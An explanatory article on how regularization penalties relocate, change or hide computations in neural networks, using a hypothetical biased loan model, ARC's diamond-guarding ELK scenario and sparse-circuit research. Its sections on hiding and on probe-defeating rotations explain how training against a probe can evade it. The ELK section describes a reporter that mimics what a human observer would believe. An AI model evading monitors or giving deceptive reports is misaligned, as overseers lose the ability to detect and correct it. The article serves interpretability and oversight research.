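# Training penalties that move a neural network's computation and penalties that change it

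## What a training penalty acts on and what overseers read

A training penalty, or regularizer, is a term that developers add to the quantity minimised during a neural network's training. It makes training favour some networks over others for reasons other than fit to the data. Developers have long used penalties to stop networks from memorising their training examples. Some researchers now also use them for oversight, aiming for networks whose internal workings people can read, or networks that lack a particular unwanted computation. A penalty can seem to have removed such a computation when it still continues elsewhere in the network, or in a form that the inspection tool does not detect.

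In a hypothetical case, a bank trains a language model on its past loan decisions. The model reads an application, writes a short paragraph of reasons, and approves or refuses the loan. The application form does not ask for ethnicity, but the bank's staff used to refuse more applicants from districts where most residents belong to ethnic minorities. The model learns this pattern and uses the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

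### Training with a penalty

A network's weights are the strengths of its connections. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed. Its activations are the values its neurons take on for a particular input, so they differ from one loan application to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing a learned algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output.

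Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The loan model's task loss is high when its decisions differ from those in the bank's records. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. When developers add a penalty, the procedure lowers a sum instead:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

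The developers choose λ (lambda), which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. If λ is 0.1 and the penalty is L2, the sum of the squares of all the weights, a connection of strength 2 adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 to the total. Removing it lowers the total only if the task loss rises by less than 0.4. If the connection carries postcode information that lowers the task loss by 0.5, it stays, though probably a little weaker.

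A penalty is therefore soft, meaning that a large enough gain on the task outweighs it. A hard constraint holds no matter how much breaking it would reduce the task loss. For example, the bank could cap every connection at strength 1. It could also change the architecture, the fixed plan of the network, so that no path leads from the postcode to the decision.

Penalties can act on activations as well as on weights. The loss in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* has one term for the task and two that act on activations, partly to keep pairs of activations from clustering together. Developers can also add a soft penalty to a hard rule. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one intelligible property. Some versions keep the k largest numbers and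 set the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties to that rule. Penalising the numbers outside the top k left the kept ones almost unchanged. Another penalty acted on the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the square root of the sum of squares, which is smallest when only one number is nonzero. It had a much stronger effect, and a classifier then needed far fewer of the numbers to reach high accuracy.

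### Features, superposition and circuits

The loan model is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. For each word or word fragment, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it, so later layers can use whatever an early layer extracts from the postcode.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular mix of neurons, and its combined strength rises and falls with the property. "Postcode in a mostly minority district" would be a feature of the loan model. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of feature. One neuron in the loan model might respond to minority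 districts, car loans and misspelt street names.

A common explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A measurement along one feature's direction then gives 1 when only that feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. Many networks set negative values to zero, which removes this interference when only one of the three features is present. When two occur together, the reading for each falls to 0.5, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. What an observer can recover also depends on the method of reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore defines superposition by both the overlap of feature directions and the recovery of features by a given class of decoder.

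A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The loan model's circuit might include an attention head (a component that moves information between words) that copies the postcode's features to the place where the decision forms, some neurons that turn those features into an estimate of ethnicity, and the connections through which the estimate lowers the score for approval. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another application, and seeing which decisions change.

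The network function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of what happens in between. The layout is the arrangement of that function across the network's weights, neurons and layers. One function can have many layouts. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the layout but leaves every output exactly the same.

### What an overseer can read

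The bank's auditor can look at the decisions alone, comparing those for applications that differ only in postcode. This test requires no assumption about the network's internal layout, because it detects biased decisions on those applications whatever layout produces them. It misses a bias that appears only for applications unlike the ones tested.

The model's written reasons are easy to read, but they help overseers only if the steps that determine the decision are carried out in the text. The model may write "short credit history" when an ethnicity estimate in the residual stream determines the decision.

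The auditor can look beyond the text by using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe is usually linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the keyword "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer, which shows that activations can contain correct information even when the output is wrong.

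A linear probe on layer 6 works only if the layout puts the property in layer 6 and along a direction. Even when the probe works, the network may not use the property. The loan model could represent the district only to check the address, and a probe could predict ethnicity from that representation even if that representation had no influence on the decision. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore treats interventions, in which researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes, as an important check on probing. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applied this check to probes fitted by ordinary least squares, without a penalty. These probes decoded the target but failed the check, even on a toy transformer with exhaustive data. Probes with an L2 penalty on their own multipliers largely passed when the researchers used interventions to set the penalty's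 strength.

Reading circuits requires the strongest assumptions about layout. The auditor must first divide the network into parts, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all poor ways to divide it. Sparse autoencoders supply other parts, but these don't fully capture the network's activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries, the model's language-modelling loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining computation. A circuit drawn in terms of those entries would omit whatever GPT-4 computes with the part of its activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

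### Relocation, functional change and hiding

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 pairs of applications, each pair differing only in postcode, and in 80 pairs the model gives the two applications different decisions. A linear probe on layer 6 detects the ethnicity estimate. The bank then retrains the model with a penalty.

Relocation is a change of layout that leaves the network function the same. For example, a penalty on weights might gather the ethnicity estimate, previously spread over forty neurons, into two. Every applicant still gets the same answer, so the same 80 pairs still differ. This doesn't directly help the applicants, but it may help the auditor a good deal, since two neurons are easier to find and remove than forty. A penalty that spread the estimate over more neurons would also relocate it, but would make the auditor's work harder.

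A functional change is a change in the network's outputs for some inputs. Under a different penalty, the number of differing pairs might fall from 80 to 5. The bank wanted that change, but a side effect would also be a functional change, for example if the retrained model refused thirty creditworthy self-employed applicants whom it used to accept.

Hiding means that the unwanted computation continues but the oversight tool in use no longer detects it. The bank might penalise the model whenever the layer-6 probe detects ethnicity. Training could lower this penalty by deleting the model's estimate of ethnicity or by moving the estimate to a direction that the probe does not measure. If the estimate moves, the probe performs no better than chance, yet all 80 pairs still differ. This possibility is central to a dispute over whether developers should train on the signals that overseers rely on.

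Relocation and functional change are mutually exclusive, because the outputs either stay the same or change. Hiding can accompany either, because it depends on the tool as well as the network. An auditor who compares the paired applications can detect an estimate that the layer-6 probe misses. A held-out probe, one not used in training the network, might also find it in the same layer. Conversely, if the bank penalises any mention of neighbourhoods in the written reasons, the model may stop mentioning them while the layer-6 probe still detects the estimate as clearly as before.

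A tool can also miss things because of its own training. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that a concept present throughout an oracle's training could become the one it fails to report. An auditor using such an oracle could miss the ethnicity estimate even if the loan model was trained without a penalty.

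### The exchange under ARC's 2021 report

The question of whether ordinary penalties make networks harder to read came up early in the discussion of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the system's internal computation may reflect this even though the predicted video looks normal. ARC wanted to train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what had really happened.

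Training could make the reporter either a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's internal information into answers, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. On questions that people can answer correctly, both give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ only where the tampering would fool a person. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties that might favour the direct translator, including penalties on the squared L2 norm of the reporter's weights and on the time it takes to compute an answer. For each penalty, they described a case in which training might still favour the human simulator.

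A commenter asked instead whether developers could train the predictor so that interpretability tools would work better on it. The commenter suspected that dropout and L2 penalties made current models much less interpretable by leading them to spread each concept across multiple neurons. Dropout sets a random subset of activations to zero during training, so a network that kept a concept in one neuron would lose it whenever that neuron was set to zero.

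ARC replied that it was open to changing the predictor's training but "very scared" of changing its regularization. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, and its problem statement requires the modified model to achieve a similar loss in similar running time. A new penalty might greatly reduce performance. Highly polysemantic neurons might work better, and developers would then have to deal with them as they are. The commenter answered that developers could at least replace dropout. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) separates an explicit effect, the change dropout makes to the expected loss, from an implicit one, the noise it adds to the gradient updates. Developers could produce both effects by other means.

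Later evidence provides some indirect support for the suspicion about dropout. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) summarises work by Marshall and Kirchner in which spreading features across neurons makes a network robust to dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained language models of up to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout, then tried to overwrite facts stored in the BERT models among them. A gradient-based editing method succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, while a method that edits representations did about equally well on both. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, but they measured how often edits succeeded and did not locate the facts.

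The same experiments are relevant to ARC's worry about performance. The models did better without dropout when training passed over the data only once. Such training is common for large language models, whose developers have largely stopped using dropout. Adding training pressure towards readable activations has been less successful. Sharkey and colleagues report that many direct attempts have fallen short of competitive performance and allowed superposition to return.

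For L2 penalties, the evidence points the other way, if anything. Weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty, shrinks the weights a little at every step. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), small weight decay gave strong superposition, while with large weight decay the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. This doesn't fully address the commenter's point, because a network without superposition can still place each feature along a direction that mixes every neuron. A penalty that favours sparsity doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that sparse regularization can itself produce polysemantic neurons, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of dimensions.

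## What a penalty can change, in mathematical terms

The commenter under ARC's report wanted training to change how a network stores its concepts without harming its performance. A penalty can do this without altering any output only if different settings of the weights compute the same function. Neural networks have infinitely many such settings, so a penalty can usually move the computation without changing the function. Whether it also changes the function depends on how small the penalty can be for each function the network could compute, and researchers have calculated this minimum exactly for some simple networks.

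### Many weight settings for one function

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights, and f_θ for the function the network computes with them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a functional symmetry as a change to θ that leaves the output the same for every possible input.

A simple case involves the ReLU activation function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which sets negative values to zero. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a adds a·relu(wx) to the output. Multiplying w by ten and dividing a by ten makes the neuron's activation ten times as large but leaves its contribution to the output unchanged, because relu(10z) = 10·relu(z). The same holds for any positive factor. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, is another functional symmetry. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024)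 explains both symmetries by the fact that rescaling or reordering gives the same result whether it is done before or after the ReLU.

Many more changes are possible when one linear step directly follows another. Suppose the first step multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, giving activations h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by W₂. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x, but the activations become Mh. This is a change of basis, which puts the same information along different directions. A ReLU between the two steps acts on each neuron separately, so the only choices of M that still work are those that reorder the neurons, rescale them by positive factors, or do both.

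Transformers have several places where linear steps meet directly. An attention head scores pairs of words by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector, so an invertible matrix M applied to one cancels against its inverse applied to the other. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating these vectors. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this limits M to rotations and rescalings within separate planes. The vectors that carry information from word to word can still be rotated in any way without changing the output, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this to make models easier to compress.

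The residual stream has this freedom too. Before each layer, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the list of numbers by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so developers can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the function if they rotate the weights to match (*ARO*, 2026). RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) notes that a general rotation works only after developers merge those gains into the neighbouring weights. If they leave the gains in place, they can still reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older alternative, allows less.

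Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how different two layouts of one function can look in networks with a single hidden layer. They measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of inputs, and found that two networks computing exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. One reason is that a network can contain neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, which respond to the input and so affect the pattern, but never affect the output. The range of possible patterns grows as the network gets wider, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. Two loan models with identical decisions could therefore look unrelated to an auditor who compares their activations.

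### The cost of computing a function

Let C(θ) be the penalty on a particular setting of the weights. The representation cost of a function f is the smallest penalty with which the network can compute it:

R(f) = min C(θ) over all θ with f_θ = f

Penalised training looks for the θ that minimises L(f_θ) + λC(θ), where L is the task loss. The task loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so the search can proceed in two stages. First, find the cheapest weights for each function, which lowers its penalty to R(f). Then find the function that minimises

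L(f) + λR(f)

Searching over weights with a penalty on them reaches the same minimum as searching over functions with the corresponding penalty on functions. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, set this out for any model with adjustable parameters and any penalty on them. They also give conditions under which it extends to functions that the model can approximate but never compute exactly. Every penalty on weights is therefore also a penalty on functions, although developers rarely know which functions it favours.

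A network with one neuron makes the calculation easy. Let f(x) = a·relu(wx), with both weights positive, and let the correct function be 2·relu(x). For positive x the output is awx, so the function depends only on the product aw. With an L2 penalty, the total loss is

(aw − 2)² + λ(a² + w²)

At λ = 0, every pair of weights with aw = 2 is a minimum. The settings (1, 2) and (√2, √2) compute the same function, but the penalty is 1 + 4 = 5 for the first and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second. Switching from the first to the second therefore lowers the penalty but only moves the computation between the two weights.

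When λ is above zero, the function changes as well. Since a² + w² = 2aw + (a − w)², the smallest value of a² + w² for a given product p is 2p, reached when the weights are equal. The two-stage search then minimises (p − 2)² + 2λp, which gives p = 2 − λ when λ is below 2. At λ = 0.1, the product is 1.9, so an input of 10 gives 19 instead of 20.

| Weights (a, w) | Product aw | Task loss | Penalty | Total loss at λ = 0.1 |
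|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| (√2, √2) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| (√1.9, √1.9) | 1.9 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.39 |

In this example most of the improvement on (1, 2) comes from relocation, and the functional change adds only 0.01.

The penalty squares each weight, but the resulting penalty on the function is 2p, which is proportional to the absolute value of the slope. A penalty on the square of the slope, λp², would give a best slope of 2/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. The absolute-value penalty subtracts λ from the slope, so the best slope is exactly zero once λ reaches 2. If the correct slope were 0.05, a λ of 0.1 would be enough to remove the connection. An L2 penalty on two successive layers can therefore delete a weak path and leave a strong one almost intact. If the loan model's path from postcode to decision behaved like this neuron, the penalty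 would remove the bias only if the path contributed little to fitting the bank's records.

### When a penalty only relocates

The identity used above has a general form. For any setting of the weights,

C(θ) = R(f_θ) + excess

where the excess is what the current weights cost beyond the cheapest weights for the same function. Training can remove the excess by relocation alone, but it can lower R only by changing the function. For the setting (1, 2), R is 4 and the excess is 1.

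A penalty moves a network's computation without changing it if R(f) is the same for every function f the network could compute. The penalty then affects only which weights the network uses to compute a function. In the one-neuron network, (a − w)² is such a penalty. It is zero whenever the two weights are equal, whatever their product, so training ends at (√2, √2) for every positive λ, and the slope remains exactly 2.

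If R differs between functions, the penalty will generally change the function too. Developers could try to prevent this by holding the task loss at its minimum and choosing the weights with the smallest penalty. This works in the one-neuron example because only a slope of 2 brings the task loss to zero. In a larger network, several functions may fit the training data equally well, and the penalty then still determines which of them the network learns.

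A network can reduce a penalty without doing worse on the task if the penalty acts on a quantity that the output does not depend on. Suppose the developers penalise only w². The weights a = 200 and w = 0.01 still give a slope of 2, and the penalty falls to 0.0001. A penalty on the size of the neuron's activation would fail in the same way, because the outgoing weight can make up for any reduction. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) therefore argue that limiting the weights of one layer and not the other makes no sense for ReLU networks.

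Relocation can also help an overseer. An L2 penalty removes the incoming weights of a neuron that has no outgoing weights, which doesn't affect any output. In the networks that Theiss and colleagues studied, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares eliminated all such unused features if the remaining neurons could compute the function on their own. Under a further condition, only one pattern of similarities between inputs remained possible, and each feature counted in it in proportion to its contribution to the function. A probe that had detected ethnicity only in an unused neuron would then stop detecting it, which is the correct result because that neuron had never influenced a decision.

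### Why a fixed probe can fail

The loan model illustrates how a change of basis can defeat a probe. Suppose one of its layers has two activations. The first, e, is 1 if the applicant's district is mostly minority and 0 otherwise. The second, c, measures the strength of the applicant's credit history and is always positive. The next step is linear and computes the approval score 3c − 2e. The auditor's probe classifies the district as mostly minority whenever the first activation is above 0.5.

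For an applicant with e = 1 and c = 2, the activations are (1, 2), the score is 4, and the probe gives the right answer. If M is a quarter turn, it changes the activations from (e, c) to (−c, e), and the next layer's weights change from (−2, 3) to (−3, −2) to undo it. The applicant's activations become (−2, 1), and the score is still (−3)(−2) + (−2)(1) = 4. Every applicant gets the same score as before, and those who live in a minority district still lose two points for it. But the probe now never reports a minority district, because the first activation holds the credit history with its sign reversed.

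The estimate of ethnicity can now be read from the second activation as easily as before. In general, a probe that multiplies the activations by a row of weights uᵀ has to use uᵀM⁻¹ after the change. An auditor will find this direction by training a new probe, but not by reusing the old one. If the bank had penalised the old probe's detections, this rotation would have brought the penalty to zero with no loss of accuracy on the task.

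Sweeney tested such changes on real language models by reordering the coordinates of their residual streams and flipping some of the signs. The outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. Sweeney then took a small weight update trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and transferred it to a rearranged copy of the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Sweeney applied the same reordering and sign flips to the update, the model's accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally. When Sweeney reordered the update correctly but left out the sign flips, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than without the update.

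A network could rotate its activations, but training won't necessarily make it do so. Sweeney also compared models fine-tuned from a common base, and in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, between 96.2% and 100% of the coordinates stayed in the same positions. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave the layout of the residual stream mostly unchanged, which is encouraging for auditors who reuse a probe on an updated model. However, those models weren't trained with a penalty that rewarded moving a feature to where a probe couldn't detect it.

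### What researchers have proved for simpler networks

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) proved in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* that the absolute-value effect in the one-neuron example holds for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. An L2 penalty on both layers has the same minima, up to rescaling, as an absolute-value penalty on the outgoing weights alone, with each neuron's incoming weight vector capped at length 1. The proof rescales each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, as (√2, √2) does in the example. If the network has several outputs, the absolute-value penalty becomes the sum of the lengths of the neurons' outgoing weight vectors, a form of penalty that tends to remove whole neurons.

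Savarese and colleagues found R(f) exactly for functions of a single input, computed by one hidden layer with as many ReLU neurons as necessary. Their penalty is half the sum of the squared weights and leaves out the biases, the constants that set where each neuron switches on. They proved that

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total amount by which the function's slope changes from left to right, and the second term depends on the slopes at the two far ends. For 2·relu(x), the slope changes once, from 0 to 2, so both terms equal 2. The value found above was 4 because the penalty there did not include the factor of one half. An L2 penalty on the weights of such a network therefore penalizes bending, and joining the data points with straight lines is always among the fits with the lowest penalty. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View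 of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the result to functions of several inputs, where the formula is considerably more complicated.

For linear networks, which have no activation function, the results cover any depth. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, showed that a fully connected linear network with d layers can compute a matrix at a cost of

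R = d × (σ₁^(2/d) + σ₂^(2/d) + …)

provided that its layers are wide enough. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the independent channels through which the matrix passes information. Compare a matrix that has two channels of strength 1 with a matrix that has one channel of strength √2. With a single layer, both cost 2. With two layers they cost 4 and about 2.8, and with four layers 8 and about 4.8. The same L2 penalty therefore favours functions with fewer channels more strongly as the network gets deeper.

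Dai and colleagues also showed that the way a network's layers are connected can change a penalty's effect even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Suppose a two-layer linear network gives its two inputs weights of 3 and 4 in the output. If the layers are fully connected, the minimum L2 penalty is 10, the same as for weights of 5 and 0. In a "diagonal" network, where each input has its own separate path to the output, the minimum penalties are 14 and 10. The same penalty therefore favors ignoring the second input in the diagonal network but not in the fully connected one. A bank that hoped an L2 penalty would make its model ignore the postcode would need to know which kind of network it had.

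Ongie and Parhi proved that, under certain conditions, the cost for ReLU networks is no longer convex when there are more than two layers, so a blend of two functions can have a higher cost than either function alone. They didn't obtain a formula as simple as the one for a single input, and their theorems apply only to feedforward networks, in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before it.

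### What carries over to transformers

The definition of R(f) and the two-stage argument apply to any architecture, including transformers. The formulas depend on the architecture, and none of the results above covers a whole transformer.

The residual stream makes the penalty harder to determine, because it lets information reach the output through paths of many different lengths. Dai and colleagues studied linear networks of this kind and determined the penalty only in two limits. It approaches that of the shortest path alone as the function becomes very small, and that of the longest path alone as the function becomes very large.

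If a normalisation step divides out the scale of its input, the weights that feed it can all shrink by the same factor without changing the output. In a transformer that applies RMSNorm before every layer and again at the end, this is true of all the weights that write to the residual stream, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. An L2 penalty on only those weights could therefore fall almost to zero while the function stayed the same.

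Some parts of the theory apply to individual components. When a network uses two matrices only through their product, half the sum of their squared entries is at least the sum of the product's singular values, and can equal it, as Neyshabur and colleagues recount. An attention head without rotary position encoding uses its query and key matrices this way, so an L2 penalty on them favours heads that compare words along few directions. With rotary encoding, fewer settings of the matrices produce the same computation, and the formula gives only a lower limit on the penalty. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, by Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, reports experiments on attention layers with effects similar to those in its simpler models, where weight decay shifted training from an L2-like preference towards an absolute-value one. The shift had a lasting effect even after they switched weight decay off.

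All of these theorems describe the minimum of the total loss, but training may stop somewhere else. Moving a computation without changing any output can also affect what the network learns next, because two settings of the weights that compute the same function can respond differently to the same training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling a head's query weights up and its key weights down leaves the function unchanged but alters the gradients, including which heads have the largest ones. In the one-neuron network, a small gradient step changes the product aw by an amount proportional to a² + w². If the developers began training towards a new slope, the product would at first change 5/4 as fast from the setting (1, 2) as from (√2, √2).

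*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the penalty from training itself when a network is too complicated to analyse. Once training has settled, any remaining slope in the task loss must be balanced by an opposite slope in some penalty, explicit or implied, so Rudoler and colleagues search for the penalty that fits best. To test an estimate, they train again with that penalty made explicit, in place of the original procedure. If they get the same weights, they regard the two procedures as equivalent on the training set. They found that dropout acts partly like an L2 penalty, which gets stronger as the dropout rate rises. The commenter under ARC's report had named dropout and L2 penalties as separate possible causes, but their effects seem to overlap.

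### Agreement on the training data and on all inputs

Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example and still compute different functions. The task loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so a penalty can change all the other outputs without raising the loss. Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases is trained only on positive inputs, and the correct output is always 2x. The functions 2·relu(x) and 2x both fit perfectly, but for an input of −1 the first gives 0 and the second gives −2. The first needs one neuron, and its smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4. The second needs another neuron for negative inputs, which raises that sum to 8. The L2 penalty therefore favours the first function, however small λ is, and so determines the output for negative inputs, which the training data don't constrain.

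A penalty may also fail to determine which function a network learns. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden neurons, to fit the same ten points under a very weak L2 penalty. Both fitted the points with the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, but they computed different functions. Between some of the points, one network's slope changed abruptly and the other's changed gradually. The penalty was the same for both because it depends only on the total change in slope.

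Theiss and colleagues studied an even smaller case, the XOR task. It has four possible inputs, each a pair of zeros and ones, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of the pair is 1. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks on the task from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. All six solve the task, but the two families compute different functions when the inputs can take other values, and their internal patterns of similarity are nearly uncorrelated.

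Researchers can state the distinction in terms of a set of inputs. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines representation cost as the smallest sum of squared weights that lets a network match f on every input in such a set. If the set contains only the training examples, the network with the smallest sum may give any output on other inputs. Relocation, as defined earlier, requires the same output for every possible input, and no finite test can establish that by itself. If all of the auditor's 1,000 pairs of applications came from salaried employees, a retrained loan model could match the old one on every pair but treat self-employed applicants differently, and the auditor would mistake this functional change for a relocation.

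## Penalties on weights and connections

An L2 penalty can remove a weak path through a network, but it doesn't limit how many paths remain. Researchers who want circuits small enough to understand have therefore begun to limit the number of connections directly, while training a new network or by retraining an existing one. If the loan model had fewer connections, the auditor would have fewer routes to check between the postcode and the decision.

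### Training with most weights at zero

The L0 norm of a network is its number of nonzero weights. Unlike the L2 penalty, it depends on the directions in which the network stores features. Suppose a neuron reads only the first of two activations, with incoming weights (2, 0). If the activations rotate by 45 degrees, the neuron needs weights of (√2, √2) to compute the same thing. The sum of squares is 4 in both cases, but the number of nonzero weights rises from one to two. A limit on nonzero weights can therefore rule out rotations that don't change the L2 penalty. It favours layouts in which each concept has its own neuron or channel, meaning a single coordinate of the residual stream.

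In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied such a limit to transformers that predict Python code, using a hard rule instead of a penalty. After every training step, they kept the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights still received gradient updates, so a connection could return if one step made its weight larger than one of those kept. They began training with all the weights in use and reduced the number steadily, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping a quarter of them wherever components read or write.

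On a toy language task, Gao and colleagues tried a soft penalty on a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights. When the penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they had to stop rewarding sparsity beyond a set level. Even then, the loss was slightly higher than with the hard rule at every level of sparsity.

### From a sparse model to a circuit

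To find out whether sparse models are easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks. In each, the model must choose between two possible next tokens (words or word fragments). One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string.

For each task they pruned the model, which means they removed as much of it as they could while it still performed the task. They divided the model into very small nodes, such as a single neuron or the point where a component reads one residual channel. The edges between nodes are the nonzero weights. Every node has a mask, an adjustable number that keeps the node if it is positive and removes it otherwise. A removed node stays at its average activation over the training text. The weights stay fixed, and gradient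 descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. Pruning thus uses a soft penalty of its own. Switching a node on or off is an abrupt step with no useful slope, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The search ends with the smallest circuit it can find at a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

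Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. The two models had a similar loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When they removed only a task's circuit from the sparse model, performance on that task fell sharply.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal raises the score of the matching mark. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are outside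 this circuit.

A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a stronger test. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head compares that average with a threshold to determine whether one closing bracket or two should follow. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause an error. The full, unpruned model made that error, and so did dense models of similar capability. A code comment containing extra opening brackets produced the opposite mistake. The circuit predicted failures on inputs unlike those used for pruning, which is good evidence that it describes the full model.

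OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an account for general readers, describes the string circuit as sufficient and necessary for its task. Both claims rest on tests that replace activations with their averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass stricter tests, which replace a supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on any other input.

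### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss on ordinary code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar capability, partly because current chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights leave those blocks mostly filled with zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

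Sparse and dense models are also each trained from scratch, so a sparse model can learn a different function rather than a rearranged version of the dense model's. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models had high losses on largely the same tokens. Their losses were about as correlated as those of two dense models with different random starting weights. By that measure, sparse training changes the function about as much as repeating the dense training would. A bank that trained a sparse loan model could read that model's circuits, but those circuits might not describe the dense model the bank already used.

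Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap with bridges. A bridge is a pair of maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's activations and back. There is one before every attention layer and every MLP, the block of neurons that follows it. The researchers leave the dense model as it is and train the sparse model and the bridges together. They add three terms to the usual prediction loss:

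- The first penalises errors in translating activations in either direction.
- The second applies when the dense model processes the text up to some layer and the sparse model finishes. It penalises the KL divergence between the result and the dense model's own output. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical.
- The third does the same when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

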